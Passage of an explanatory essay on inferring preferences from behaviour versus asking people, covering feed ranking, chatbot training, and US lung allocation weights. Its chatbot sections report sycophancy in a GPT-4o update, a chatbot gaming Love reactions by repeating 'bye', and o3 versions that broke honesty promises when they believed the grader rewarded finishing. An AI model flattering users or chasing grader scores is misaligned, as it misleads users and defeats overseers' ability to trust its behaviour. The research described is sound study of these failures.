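Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this idea mathematically. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each visit to the platform has two phases.

In the first, the considered self is interested. Each item is worth $v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability $q$, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second phase, the considered self has had enough, but the impulsive self goes on to another item with probability $p$, which the researchers call the content's *moreishness*. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one wastes time worth $W$. Adding the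 two phases gives

$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The considered self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Average session (items) | User's utility per visit |
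|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 (a visit would give −4) |

The platform can observe only the middle column, so its changes seem to be working until the user suddenly quits the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives users zero utility, leaving them no better off than if they had never visited.

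Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. Suppose the platform instead leaves $p$ at 0 and finds content that holds the considered self's interest for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.93. Sessions again average 14 items, but utility is now 7 instead of 1. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this improvement from the case in the third row of the table.

Often $v$ and $p$ change together, because absorbing videos may also be better ones. If $v$ rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, utility is highest at a $p$ of about 0.68, where sessions average 12 items and utility is 9.7. Up to that point, engagement and utility rise together, but beyond it sessions get longer while utility falls. A platform that maximizes session length will stop at a $p$ of about 0.93, where sessions average 24 items and utility is zero.

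The platform in the model cares only about its users, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. A charity that reordered people's feeds would make the same mistake if it judged its success by session length. However, the model assumes that people can predict how much they will get out of a visit. Real users who are too optimistic might keep returning to an app that makes them worse off. Users' considered preferences may also be wrong, for instance if they leave no time for fun.

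Behaviour can still be useful evidence of what people want. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, although the gains were uneven. But economists usually estimate such gains from people's choices, so this evidence can't fully answer the objection that choices are misleading.

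### Twitter's ranking and users' answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether engagement and stated preferences differ on Twitter, now X, by asking users about the tweets its algorithm picked for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all these tweets in a random order, so they didn't know which list a tweet came from.

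The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations. (One standard deviation is a typical amount of variation among the newest tweets, and researchers commonly call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
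| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first, which suggests that they preferred the algorithm. When asked, however, users preferred it only slightly, and they liked its choice of political tweets less. The algorithm was doing more than showing people the angry accounts they had chosen to follow, because both lists reflected whom they followed.

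Milli and colleagues then built a third list from each person's answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and made readers happier.

But almost all the drop in partisanship in the new list came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed these answers might shelter people from their opponents' views and from attacks on their own side, while still showing them attacks on the other side. On Facebook, by contrast, using people's answers reduced the bias against friends of another race or religion. On reflection, people may dislike their racial bias but endorse their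 political bias.

The researchers partly solved this by breaking ties between tweets in favor of the least hostile ones instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, the ranking no longer reflects only stated preferences, because the researchers added a penalty for hostility that users didn't ask for.

The third list is weak evidence of what a full platform would look like, because it was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. Saying you want fewer angry tweets is easy, so some participants may have described the kind of reader they would like to be.

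### Experiments on working feeds

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, whereas several recent experiments have changed people's feeds for days or months. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article from The Decoder, describes one with 1,256 American users of X. Moving hostile political posts lower in their feeds for ten days made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party, relative to their own, on a 100-point scale.

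Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five groups saw feeds that the researchers reordered or added to, for example by raising posts that showed compassion or by inserting reliable news. A control group saw the platforms' usual feeds. Overall, the new feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and how warmly they felt towards the other by 1.5 points.

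Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. X's existing ranking was therefore not keeping people on the site for as long as possible. X could apparently have had slightly more engagement and slightly less hostility at once, at least among desktop browser users, since the study couldn't change feeds on phones.

The changed feeds lowered users' ratings of their experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They had no effect on well-being. A platform that wanted to use these feeds would have to decide how much annoyance a small fall in hostility is worth, and it couldn't work that out from engagement or the ratings.

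Feeds may also change the preferences they are supposed to serve. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. A system that later learns from these users will learn partly from opinions it helped to create.

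### Comparisons and reactions for chatbots

Companies that train chatbots use both stated and inferred preferences. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank alternative answers to the same request. This is elicitation, much like a discrete choice survey, and the company can choose the questions and tell people what to look for. Companies also get feedback from customers, who might click a thumbs-up, ask the question again or never come back. A thumbs-up is a deliberate opinion, but it doesn't compare answers, and customers decide when and why to give one, so a company that treats it as a sign of a good answer is making an inference.

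The distinction matters for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the request and judge the answer. Someone who submits their own business plan has a reason to want the chatbot to praise it that a contractor reading a stranger's plan does not.

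To use comparisons in training, engineers fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score $r$. They show it many pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and adjust it to reduce the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})}}.$$

The fraction is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a person would choose the preferred answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The chatbot then answers new requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Similarly, engineers can fit a model that predicts customers' reactions and use its prediction as the score.

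The chatbot may then get a high score without giving a good answer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that engineers trained partly to attract Love reactions, which users could give by pressing a button under a message. Users had often given them to friendly goodbyes, which may well have deserved them. As engineers increased the weight on Love reactions, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and at the highest weight the chatbot sometimes said "bye" over and over.

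### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, and gives each signal a weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

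That can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a bad business plan.

| | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the thumbs-up signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.84 and the flattering answer scores 0.72. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68. The two tie when the weight is one third, so a modest change to the weights can reverse which answer training favours. Engineers who add several new signals one after another may cause this reversal without noticing.

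OpenAI's checks before the release relied on similar evidence. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped to train the model, so their approval in a trial was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

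Thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause of the episode. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations may also have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Sycophancy has outlasted that update, and it also occurs in other companies' models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic used software to look for it in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It appeared in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures don't show what caused it, but they suggest that an average over all conversations can hide higher rates on the subjects where people most want agreement.

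### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can learn the wrong lesson even when the signals reward the right answer, unlike in the business plan example. If the *grader*, the automated process that scores answers in training, always rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the developers' aims and one that pursues high scores will behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

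The experiment used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. Two copies of each version were trained further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. Each copy then did coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

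| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, where the leaders wanted tasks finished, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. A model guided only by its developers' wishes would have done the opposite. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the late version followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders more than the early one did.

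To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. However, the trend in o3 varied between tests, and all the tests involved coding. We also can't infer from them how often the released o3, which did have safety training, would behave this way.

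These results add a risk for anyone choosing the signals. Correcting the costs in a reward model fixes what the grader rewards, but the chatbot may still have learned to seek whatever earns a high score. If so, it could behave well when its input suggests it will be graded and unpredictably otherwise. More training with a better grader might not help, because a model that pursues high scores would do well in that training too.

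### Remedies

Platforms can let users say what they want. Facebook has "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, but Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) says that pressing one only temporarily changes the scores of that video and similar ones. Meta also points out that someone might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Unless each press counts for much more than a like, the likes will soon outweigh it. Designers can also make it easier to stop, for example by turning off autoplay or adding breaks. In the two-selves model, this gives the considered self more chances to leave.

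Surveys collect deliberate answers without waiting for people to press a button. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company now asks some users whether videos match their interests and trains a model on the answers to predict what others would say. Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's measure, the earlier recommendations matched people's true interests only 48.3% of the time. Using these predictions improves on relying only on watch time, but they are one more input to the existing formula, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. Their effect depends on the weight Meta chooses to give them. Meta also counts higher engagement among the benefits, so it may have less reason to use the survey when the answers conflict with engagement.

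Another option is to measure long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to give much more weight after the GPT-4o episode. One sign of it is whether people come back, since opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender that Arpit Agarwal and colleagues designed around this idea. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to get something out of it. In the table of the two selves, the user comes back whether each visit is worth 5 or 1.

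*The Inversion Problem* favours a remedy that models the mental state itself. A hospital could record how long each radiologist has been on shift and train its software to predict what a rested radiologist would say. A video app could give less weight to videos people watch through autoplay than to those they search for. An earlier method by Milli and other colleagues uses passive signals such as watch time only as far as they help predict what people say they want.

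These models come closer than the others to solving the problem, but they need the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. Somebody has to decide that the search reflects what the user wants and the autoplay doesn't. A platform can at least test that decision by asking a random sample of people the next day which videos they were glad to have watched, and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. It would have to keep those answers out of the training data, or the system might learn to recommend videos that people like to say they enjoyed.

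## Both methods on one system: donor lungs in the United States

The designers of the US rules for allocating donor lungs inferred the weights in their old policy and also asked people what the weights should be, then compared the results before choosing new weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for ranking patients. When lungs become available, a computer uses the rules to rank the patients on the national waiting list. The local procurement organisation, which recovers the organs, then offers the lungs to each patient's hospital in that order.

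The formula is a sum of points with weights that people chose. It is not a learned system, although some of its inputs are statistical predictions of how long a patient will live. Choosing the weights raises the same problem as setting costs for a learned system, and all of these weights are public.

### Distance first, then need

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, describe the rule that applied from November 2017. It divided patients into zones by distance from the donor's hospital, with boundaries at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles. (All miles in this section are nautical, about 15% longer than ordinary miles.) Everyone in the innermost zone ranked above everyone in the next, however ill they were. Within each zone, the rule sorted patients by age bracket and by whether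 their blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible with it. It used a medical score from 0 to 100 last. The score combined a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant, and survival without one counted twice as much as survival with one.

Under this rule, a patient 200 miles away with a medical score of 50 would get the lungs before a patient 251 miles away with a score of 90. The network wanted to replace the zones with a single score that gave patients points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, being hard to match, being under 18, having once donated an organ, and being close to the donor. A very ill patient could then rank above a less ill patient who was a few miles closer, but the network had to decide how many miles each point of illness should be worth.

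### Putting a price on the old rule

Stewart and colleagues tried to work out what the old rule implied. They used 6,466 ranked lists from 2018 for lungs from adult donors, with an average of 402 patients on each. They fitted a rank-ordered logit, the same kind of model that Björkegren and colleagues used for Mexico's cash grants. For adults with the donor's blood type, the fitted score is

$$\text{score} = 0.040 \times \text{medical score} - 0.007 \times \text{miles} + 1.008 .$$

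A compatible but different blood type changes the last term to −1.008, and a patient under 12 loses another 1.601. The two patients above, if both have the donor's blood type, come out like this:

| | Medical score | Miles | Calculation | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50 | 200 | 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 | 1.608 |
| Patient B | 90 | 251 | 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 | 2.851 |

Patient B now comes first. The extra 51 miles subtract about 0.36 from B's total, while the extra 40 points of medical score add 1.6. One point of medical score offsets about 5.7 miles (0.040/0.007).

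So a formula fitted to the old rule reverses the old rule's decision in the kind of case that had made people want to change it. This is because the old rule did not trade illness against distance at a fixed rate. Distance did not matter within a zone, but no amount of illness could outweigh a zone boundary. The model assumes that every mile counts the same, so it replaces this strict priority with a fixed trade-off. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their −0.007 blends zero importance within zones with infinite importance across them.

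Because a computer applied the old rule without mistakes, the random part of the model mainly accounts for the mismatch between a rule with steps and a formula with straight lines. The formula reproduced the old rankings fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. But that figure measures agreement across whole lists, often hundreds of patients long, and the lungs usually go to someone near the top.

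### Where 81% comes from

To rank the factors by importance, the researchers then multiplied each factor's coefficient by the difference between its best and worst values in the data. Dividing each result by the total gives a percentage. The last column shows the percentages when the maximum distance is set to 1,000 miles.

| Factor | Best to worst | Difference in score | Weight | Weight if distance stops at 1,000 miles |
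|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 4,415 miles | 30.91 | 81% | 48% |
| Medical score | 96 to 0 | 3.85 | 10% | 27% |
| Blood type | Identical or not | 2.02 | 5% | 14% |
| Age | 12 and over, or under 12 | 1.60 | 4% | 11% |

Distance gets 81% of the weight because someone on the lists happened to be 4,415 miles from the donor. Few surgeons would send lungs that far. Both columns use the same rule and coefficients, but the weight on distance falls by two-fifths when the range is more realistic. If the range stopped at 500 miles, distance would have 32% of the weight and the medical score 35%.

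Alcorn (2020) acknowledges this in a footnote to *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* and adds that distance still mattered more than any other factor over less extreme ranges. According to the published coefficients, that is true only for ranges above about 550 miles. The exchange rate of 5.7 miles per point doesn't depend on the range, so it is a better summary of the fitted formula than any of these percentages.

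### Asking 196 people

Alcorn's report covers the other method, asking people. In the summer of 2020, 196 people rated the planned factors against each other in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process, which turns ratings from 1 to 9 into weights. They took eight minutes on average. Of these people, 44% were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients, relatives or donors, and 9% were staff of procurement organisations. According to OPTN's minutes for 15 October (OPTN 2020), many in the patient group lived around Washington, D.C., because a member of the network's lung committee had encouraged them to take part. The committee, which includes transplant doctors and patient representatives, did the same exercise.

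| Factor | Inferred from old rule | Community | Lung committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% |
| Hard to match | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| Past organ donor | not in rule | 11% | 9% |

The community column gives six groups equal weight, so about ten members of the general public count as much as 86 hospital professionals. Its figures add up to 98% because of rounding. The committee's column adds up to only 91% because Alcorn's table gives 10% for patients who are hard to match. That figure should be 19%, since elsewhere in the report the committee's total for the three fairness factors (age, past donation and being hard to match) is 54%.

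Some rows also cover different things in the old rule and the survey. Under the old rule, a good match depended only on blood type, whereas the survey also asked people to consider height and antibodies. The old rule also ranked adults above young children for lungs from adult donors, so its 4% for age favoured adults, while respondents wanted to favour children.

Groups disagreed about how much priority to give the sickest patients over those likely to survive longest. In the old medical score, urgency had 67% of the weight and survival had 33%. Hospital professionals chose 56% for urgency and 44% for survival, while the general public chose 36% and 64%. The committee chose about 75% for urgency.

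Some of this disagreement may come from the question, which asked about survival for one year after a transplant. The comments show that many people were thinking about longer periods. In the minutes for 21 October (OPTN, 2020), the committee's chair said that recipients almost always survive the first year, so one-year survival does little to distinguish between patients. Several members said they would have answered differently about long-term survival. A doctor who gave one-year survival a low weight might therefore agree completely with a patient who gave a high weight to long-term survival.

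### Miles per point

At the same meeting, staff converted the survey weights into exchange rates, which avoid the problem of the 4,415-mile range.

| | Old rule | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point of medical score is worth | 5.7 miles | 184 miles | 243 miles |
| One day less of expected survival without a transplant is worth | 1.2 miles | 27 miles | 47 miles |

The difference between the old rule and the survey is therefore real, even though the 81% exaggerates it. By this measure, the community's weight on a point of medical score, relative to distance, was about 32 times the weight in the fitted version of the old rule. This comparison is rough because the old rule's figure is an average of zero and infinity. The other two figures also apply only to longer distances, because the planned points for distance didn't fall in a straight line.

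One committee member found the exchange rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if they had seen such numbers first. The survey had asked respondents to compare phrases such as "placement efficiency" and "medical urgency" without telling them how many miles or hours were involved. The staff had considered a discrete choice survey, which would have described detailed cases, but thought that method worked less well with patients.

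Members then discussed considerations that respondents might have taken into account. One member's hospital had lost a transplant team in a plane crash, so he tried to avoid flying. Others hoped that faster placement would mean fewer wasted lungs, though they had little evidence of how many. In an informal poll at the end, 14 of 16 members still put urgency ahead of efficiency.

### How the committee settled on 10%

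The committee gave efficiency a final weight of 10%, the same as in the community survey, but arrived at that figure through simulation. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*. They used a program that replays the waiting list from 2009 to 2011 under any proposed formula. For each limit on how far lungs typically travel, they searched for the weights that minimised deaths on the waiting list without widening gaps between groups of patients.

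Plotting deaths against distance produced a curve. With less than 10% of the weight on efficiency, lungs travelled farther but few extra patients survived. Above 10%, travel fell but deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%, where the curve bends. Some formulas kept the typical distance the same as under the old rule and still prevented more than 100 deaths a year in the simulation.

This improves on the survey because the committee could see the consequences of each weight. However, the committee still had to decide, even if only implicitly, how many miles a life was worth, because the curve doesn't determine which weight to choose. Someone who cared more about travel would accept a few more deaths and choose a higher weight, and where a smooth curve seems to bend depends partly on the scale of the axes.

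The new formula took effect on 9 March 2023. It gave 25% of the points to urgency, 25% to survival after a transplant (now measured over five years), 20% to patients under 18, 15% to those who are hard to match, 10% to efficiency and 5% to past donors. Early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). A representative of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, has argued that the formula isn't the only reason for such improvements.

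The simulation also missed at least one harm. Transplants for patients with blood type O fell after the launch, because the formula no longer favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member of the network, recalls the fall in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. In September 2023, the network gave type O patients more points.

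### Lungs that skipped the list

Procurement organisations sometimes skip the patients at the top of the ranking and offer the lungs to someone lower down, which the network calls *allocation out of sequence*. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that the practice was growing and was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients.

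HRSA suspected that the new formula was contributing to the skipping. Lungs now travel a median of about 500 miles. In its minutes for 30 October 2025, OPTN (2025) reports that the median number of hospitals among the first 25 patients on a list rose from roughly 8 to 15 after the change. Lists with more hospitals near the top also had more skipping. An organisation with 15 hospitals to contact might give up on the list and call a hospital that usually accepts.

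Two facts fit this explanation badly. Most skipping happened early in the list, before an organisation would have had to contact many hospitals. The waiting time also depends mainly on the number of patients, not hospitals. Each hospital has an hour to respond at first and then 30 minutes for each patient, even if several patients are at the same hospital, so working through 20 patients can take 11 hours. Several committee members preferred to let organisations make offers in batches, which would shorten the wait without changing anyone's priority.

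Some skipping is also hard to avoid. A hospital may accept lungs and then turn them down when the surgeon sees them, which leaves little time to start again. One member of the committee thought some skipping was necessary to keep lungs from going to waste.

### The move to 15%

On 16 October 2025, the network's Board asked the lung committee to consider changing the formula. The committee replied that it opposed any change likely to increase deaths on the waiting list. It asked the network to speed up efficiency measures the Board had already approved and to deal with the few procurement organisations responsible for most of the skipping.

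The committee then had a few days to study alternatives. One member asked whether simulations could show how much a new formula would improve compliance. According to the minutes for 13 November (OPTN, 2025), they could not, because compliance depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The simulations could therefore estimate the possible harm of giving distance more weight, but not the intended improvement in compliance.

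The mildest workable option raised the weight on efficiency to 15% and made the points fall more steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. In the simulation, lungs travelled about 100 miles less, and the number of hospitals among the first 25 patients fell from 16 to 14. That would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance.

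The steeper curve may matter more than the higher weight. Like the 81%, the weight is hard to interpret without the scale it multiplies. Under the 2023 formula, a patient 1,000 miles away got about 70% of the 10 points for efficiency, about 3 points fewer than a patient next door. Under the steeper curve, the same patient would get about 25% of 15 points, about 11 fewer than a patient next door. The penalty for being 1,000 miles away would nearly quadruple, although the weight would rise only by half.

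On 17 November, 12 committee members voted to leave the formula alone while they monitored the trend, and OPTN (2025) records no votes for any alternative. When asked which alternative they would choose if the Board insisted, nine members chose the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to approve an increase to 15% as an emergency action (OPTN 2025, Board minutes).

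HRSA's representatives also told the committee that skipping broke the network's own rules, had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and exposed the network to lawsuits. They argued that the new formula was designed to be adjusted, so the network could watch the results and correct any harm within months. An analyst from the national transplant registry warned that this might not work, because deaths on the waiting list are rare enough that a real increase could take a long time to detect. Patients who wait longer may also survive until their transplant but be much sicker when they get it, and that harm would not show up in the waiting-list death rate.

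The extra five points for efficiency came proportionally from everything else.

| Factor | From March 2023 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard to match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |
| Past organ donor | 5% | 4.7% |

The change poses the most risk to patients who already struggle to find suitable lungs. Short patients, who are more often women, get fewer transplants, and the simulations suggested that the change could reduce their chances further. Short patients with blood type O have even more difficulty. Two transplant doctors in Florida also objected on behalf of older patients with scarred lungs, who can deteriorate quickly and may need lungs from far away.

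HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the network switched to the new weights in May 2026, six months after the emergency vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, campaigned against the change with 17 other patient organisations and the ISHLT, a professional society for heart and lung transplantation. The change expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently or replaces it. The Board had not yet decided when public comments closed on 3 July.

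### Did respondents undervalue distance?

The old rule may have reflected a problem with distance that the survey missed. It kept lungs close to the donor, while respondents and the committee gave distance little weight. Once lungs began to travel farther, the people who had to place them stopped following the list. Procurement staff had given efficiency more weight than any other group in the survey, but they were only 9% of respondents. HRSA also reported that compliance fell more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new formula had changed allocation most, than in the West, where it had changed little.

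This is reasonable evidence that wider sharing made placement harder. It is weaker evidence that respondents gave distance the wrong weight, since they never saw the number of miles or hours involved. It also can't show that the old rule had the right weight, because that rule used zones and assigned no weight to distance. The zones may have limited the number of hospitals on each list without anyone having calculated the benefit. The committee chose the 10% after seeing simulated deaths and distances, so the figure didn't come from the survey alone. The simulation measured how far lungs travelled but not how much work it took to place them, which was the complaint in 2025.

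The other explanation is that the formula was sound and some procurement organisations weren't following it. The timing supports this. The network recorded less skipping of lungs in September 2025, and by the Board's meeting in November the rate had fallen close to its level before the 2023 formula. Skipping of other organs had fallen too. The new weights didn't take effect until the following May, so they can't have caused the drop. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups argued that the problem had largely gone away without the new weights.

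A few months of improvement may not last, however. Organisations knew that HRSA was watching them, and Board members worried that the organisations would go back to skipping patients once the attention faded. Compliance also tends to dip temporarily when the network changes the rules for any organ, so some of the recovery may reflect people getting used to the new system.

On balance, non-compliance explains the events of 2025 better than a mistaken survey does. A few organisations did most of the skipping, and the skipping declined while the weights stayed the same. Enforcement and faster offers are therefore a more direct remedy than taking points from patients who are hard to match. This doesn't prove that 10% was the right weight, because organisations under pressure can comply even with a formula that is too demanding.

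Costs could also be inferred from the skipping, but they would be those of the organisations that skip patients. An organisation that passes over ten patients to place lungs quickly acts as though the hours saved matter more than those patients' places in the queue. Its staff make the calls and deal with the donor's family, while the patients it skips may never find out. If the network used this behaviour to set the weights, it would give the most influence to the organisations that had broken its rules.

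Data on each organ would help separate the two explanations. If skipping stays equally low for organs whose rules haven't changed, the new lung weights probably aren't the reason. In June 2026, a Board member asked for a public display of skipping for each organ for this purpose (OPTN, 2026).

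## Whose judgements count and how to combine them

The lung survey gave equal weight to six groups of very different sizes. Every source of costs involves a similar choice about whose judgements count. A survey includes only the people its designers recruit. Data on past behaviour reflect only the people who made the decisions, such as judges but not defendants, or who used the product, so data on what an app's users want leave out people who gave up on it.

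Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, showed 837 American online workers pairs of imaginary job-matching models and estimated how much each person cared about seven measures of accuracy and fairness. They then sorted people into five clusters by their answers, instead of deciding beforehand which groups mattered. Every respondent already had a job, so the clusters could not include unemployed job seekers, even though job-matching software matters most to people looking for work.

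Even a perfect sample wouldn't show what people ought to value. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. The poll was good evidence of what Americans thought, but not that they were right. Costs from surveys or past decisions have the same limitation. Anyone who uses them needs a further reason to rely on the people whose judgements they reflect, for example that those people know best what the outcomes are like or have a right to decide.

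### Who has a claim to be heard

Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide claims for benefits. The software would get money to people sooner, but it would also reject more people who are entitled to it. Claimants know what both delays and wrongful rejections are like, and they bear the harm, which is a reason to give them a say even if they have no special knowledge. But they pay only a tiny share of the bill for mistaken payments, so if the threshold were set to suit claimants alone, the software might approve nearly everyone. It's also hard to say who is affected. Taxpayers are, and so are people who never apply because they have heard that the software flags people for fraud.

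The caseworkers who use the software see thousands of claims and may work around a system if they think its decisions are absurd. They also have their own interests, such as a manageable workload, which can conflict with those of claimants. With a consumer app, the users are usually the people affected, but the heaviest users supply most of the data.

Experts can estimate how many families fall behind on rent after a benefit claim is wrongly rejected, but that doesn't make them authorities on how bad falling behind is. The public pays for the benefits and, in a democracy, has a strong claim to decide how the state treats people. However, most members of the public have little reason to study the benefits system, and they easily outnumber claimants.

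Officials can weigh spending on benefits against spending on schools and hospitals, and voters and courts can hold them to account. But officials may also favour whatever makes their department look good. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, quote an annual report from the Australian agency that ran Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. In the report, the agency boasted that it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years.

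The company that supplies the software has the weakest claim to a say, because it may profit from speed and lose nothing when the agency wrongly refuses a family. Still, it knows what the system can do and can correct a bad setting quickly. It also has to choose the default settings before anyone else has seen the product.

These arguments support dividing the work. Experts can estimate what each mistake leads to, people who have lived with the results can say how bad they are, and accountable officials can decide how to balance one group against another. Officials might be tempted to imagine what claimants would say instead of asking them.

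### How well non-claimants guess

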